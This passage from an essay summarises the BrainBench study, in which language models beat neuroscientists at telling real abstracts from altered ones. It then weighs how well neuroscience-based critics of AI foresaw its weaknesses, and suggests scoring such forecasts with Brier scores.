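In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested how well neuroscientists predict findings in their own field. They took abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* had published in 2023 and made a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different main result, for instance a decrease in activity instead of an increase. In this test, called BrainBench, participants choose which version is real. The main set has 200 pairs.

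The neuroscientists chose a version and rated their confidence. The researchers did not ask the language models for an answer. They calculated how surprising each model found each version, using a measure called perplexity:

*perplexity = exp( −(1/t) Σ ln pᵢ )*

Here *t* is the number of tokens in the abstract and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the *i*th token. The perplexity is 4 if a model gives every token a probability of 0.25, and 5 if it gives every token 0.2. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

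The 171 neuroscientists who passed the screening averaged 63.4 per cent and the models averaged 81.4 per cent, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item raised the human score to 66.2 per cent. Models with seven billion weights did about as well as larger ones, and training one of them further on neuroscience papers raised its score by three percentage points.

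Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts. A small model they trained from scratch on the neuroscience literature, without the test items, also beat the experts. The models did much worse when given only the sentences containing the changed result, so they must have been using the rest of the abstract. Items that were hard for one model were mostly hard for the others, with an average correlation of 0.75. The correlation between models and people was only 0.15, so a team of both might do better than either.

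The test asked only for a choice between two finished abstracts, which is narrower than the paper's title suggests. This is easier than predicting a result before anyone has proposed one, and much easier than deciding which experiment to run. People or GPT-4 wrote the altered versions, and their edits may have left faint traces in the wording that only a model can detect. There is also reason to be careful about what the models had learned, because *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench. The paper concludes that language models are general pattern learners that do not depend on the structure of human language.

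BrainBench is evidence against the idea that a network trained on text can only handle language, since the networks learned regularities in how brains behave. It didn't test forecasts about AI, so it doesn't show that neuroscientists are poor at making them. But neuroscientists scored only 63 per cent on recent results in their own field, where chance is 50 per cent, so they have no obvious advantage in predicting the progress of AI.

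### Whether the critics named real gaps

Defenders of the critics can point out that developers reached today's results by adding reinforcement learning, external memory and tools, not by scaling up the language models of 2020. On this view, the critics were right about the systems that existed at the time, and the later successes came from different systems.

The defence is fair for claims about a particular kind of system, such as Mahowald and colleagues' claim about word prediction alone. It works less well for claims that language models in general would fail, or for claims made after the additions had become standard.

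Neuroscience also deserves less credit for identifying a gap if other people had noticed it too. A user who has to repeat yesterday's instructions can tell that a chatbot lacks lasting memory without knowing any neuroscience. The AI researchers on AAAI's panel named much the same weaknesses. To show that knowing about brains helped, a critic would need to have named a gap before engineers did or explained more precisely how to fill it. The theory of two learning systems perhaps has the best claim, because it explained why a single network needs interleaved training and described an alternative.

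An assessment of the critics' record also has to count their misses. Critics have also named dendrites, bodily needs and innate grammar as missing ingredients, but the leading language models became much more capable without them. If a critic lists ten such ingredients and engineers later add something similar to three of them, a reader who remembers only those three will find the list prophetic.

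Correctly identifying a weakness in an AI system doesn't show how engineers will fix it. Language models did plan badly in 2023, but reinforcement learning improved their planning without adding anything built like a prefrontal cortex. This counts against the further claim that they would plan badly until they had such a part.

Marcus is an unusual case because he never proposed imitating neurons. *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* describes a long dispute between supporters of symbol manipulation and supporters of "allegedly more brain-like systems", and Marcus has argued for combining the two approaches. When a language model gets better results by running a program or using a proof checker, it is using the kind of symbolic tool he recommended. This supports his view more than the view that machines have to become more like brains.

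A critic could forecast separately whether AI will gain an ability by a given date and what mechanism it will use, so that each claim can be scored. On continual learning, for example, a neuroscientist might give a 10 per cent chance that by the end of 2030 a model will learn an unfamiliar job over six months as well as people do, and a 90 per cent chance that, if a model does manage it, it will do so by replaying stored experience into its weights. If a model succeeded by then using only text files, both forecasts would get a Brier score of 0.81, where 0 is perfect. If it succeeded through replay, the first forecast would still score 0.81 but the second would score 0.01, because the neuroscientist was wrong about the date but right about the mechanism.
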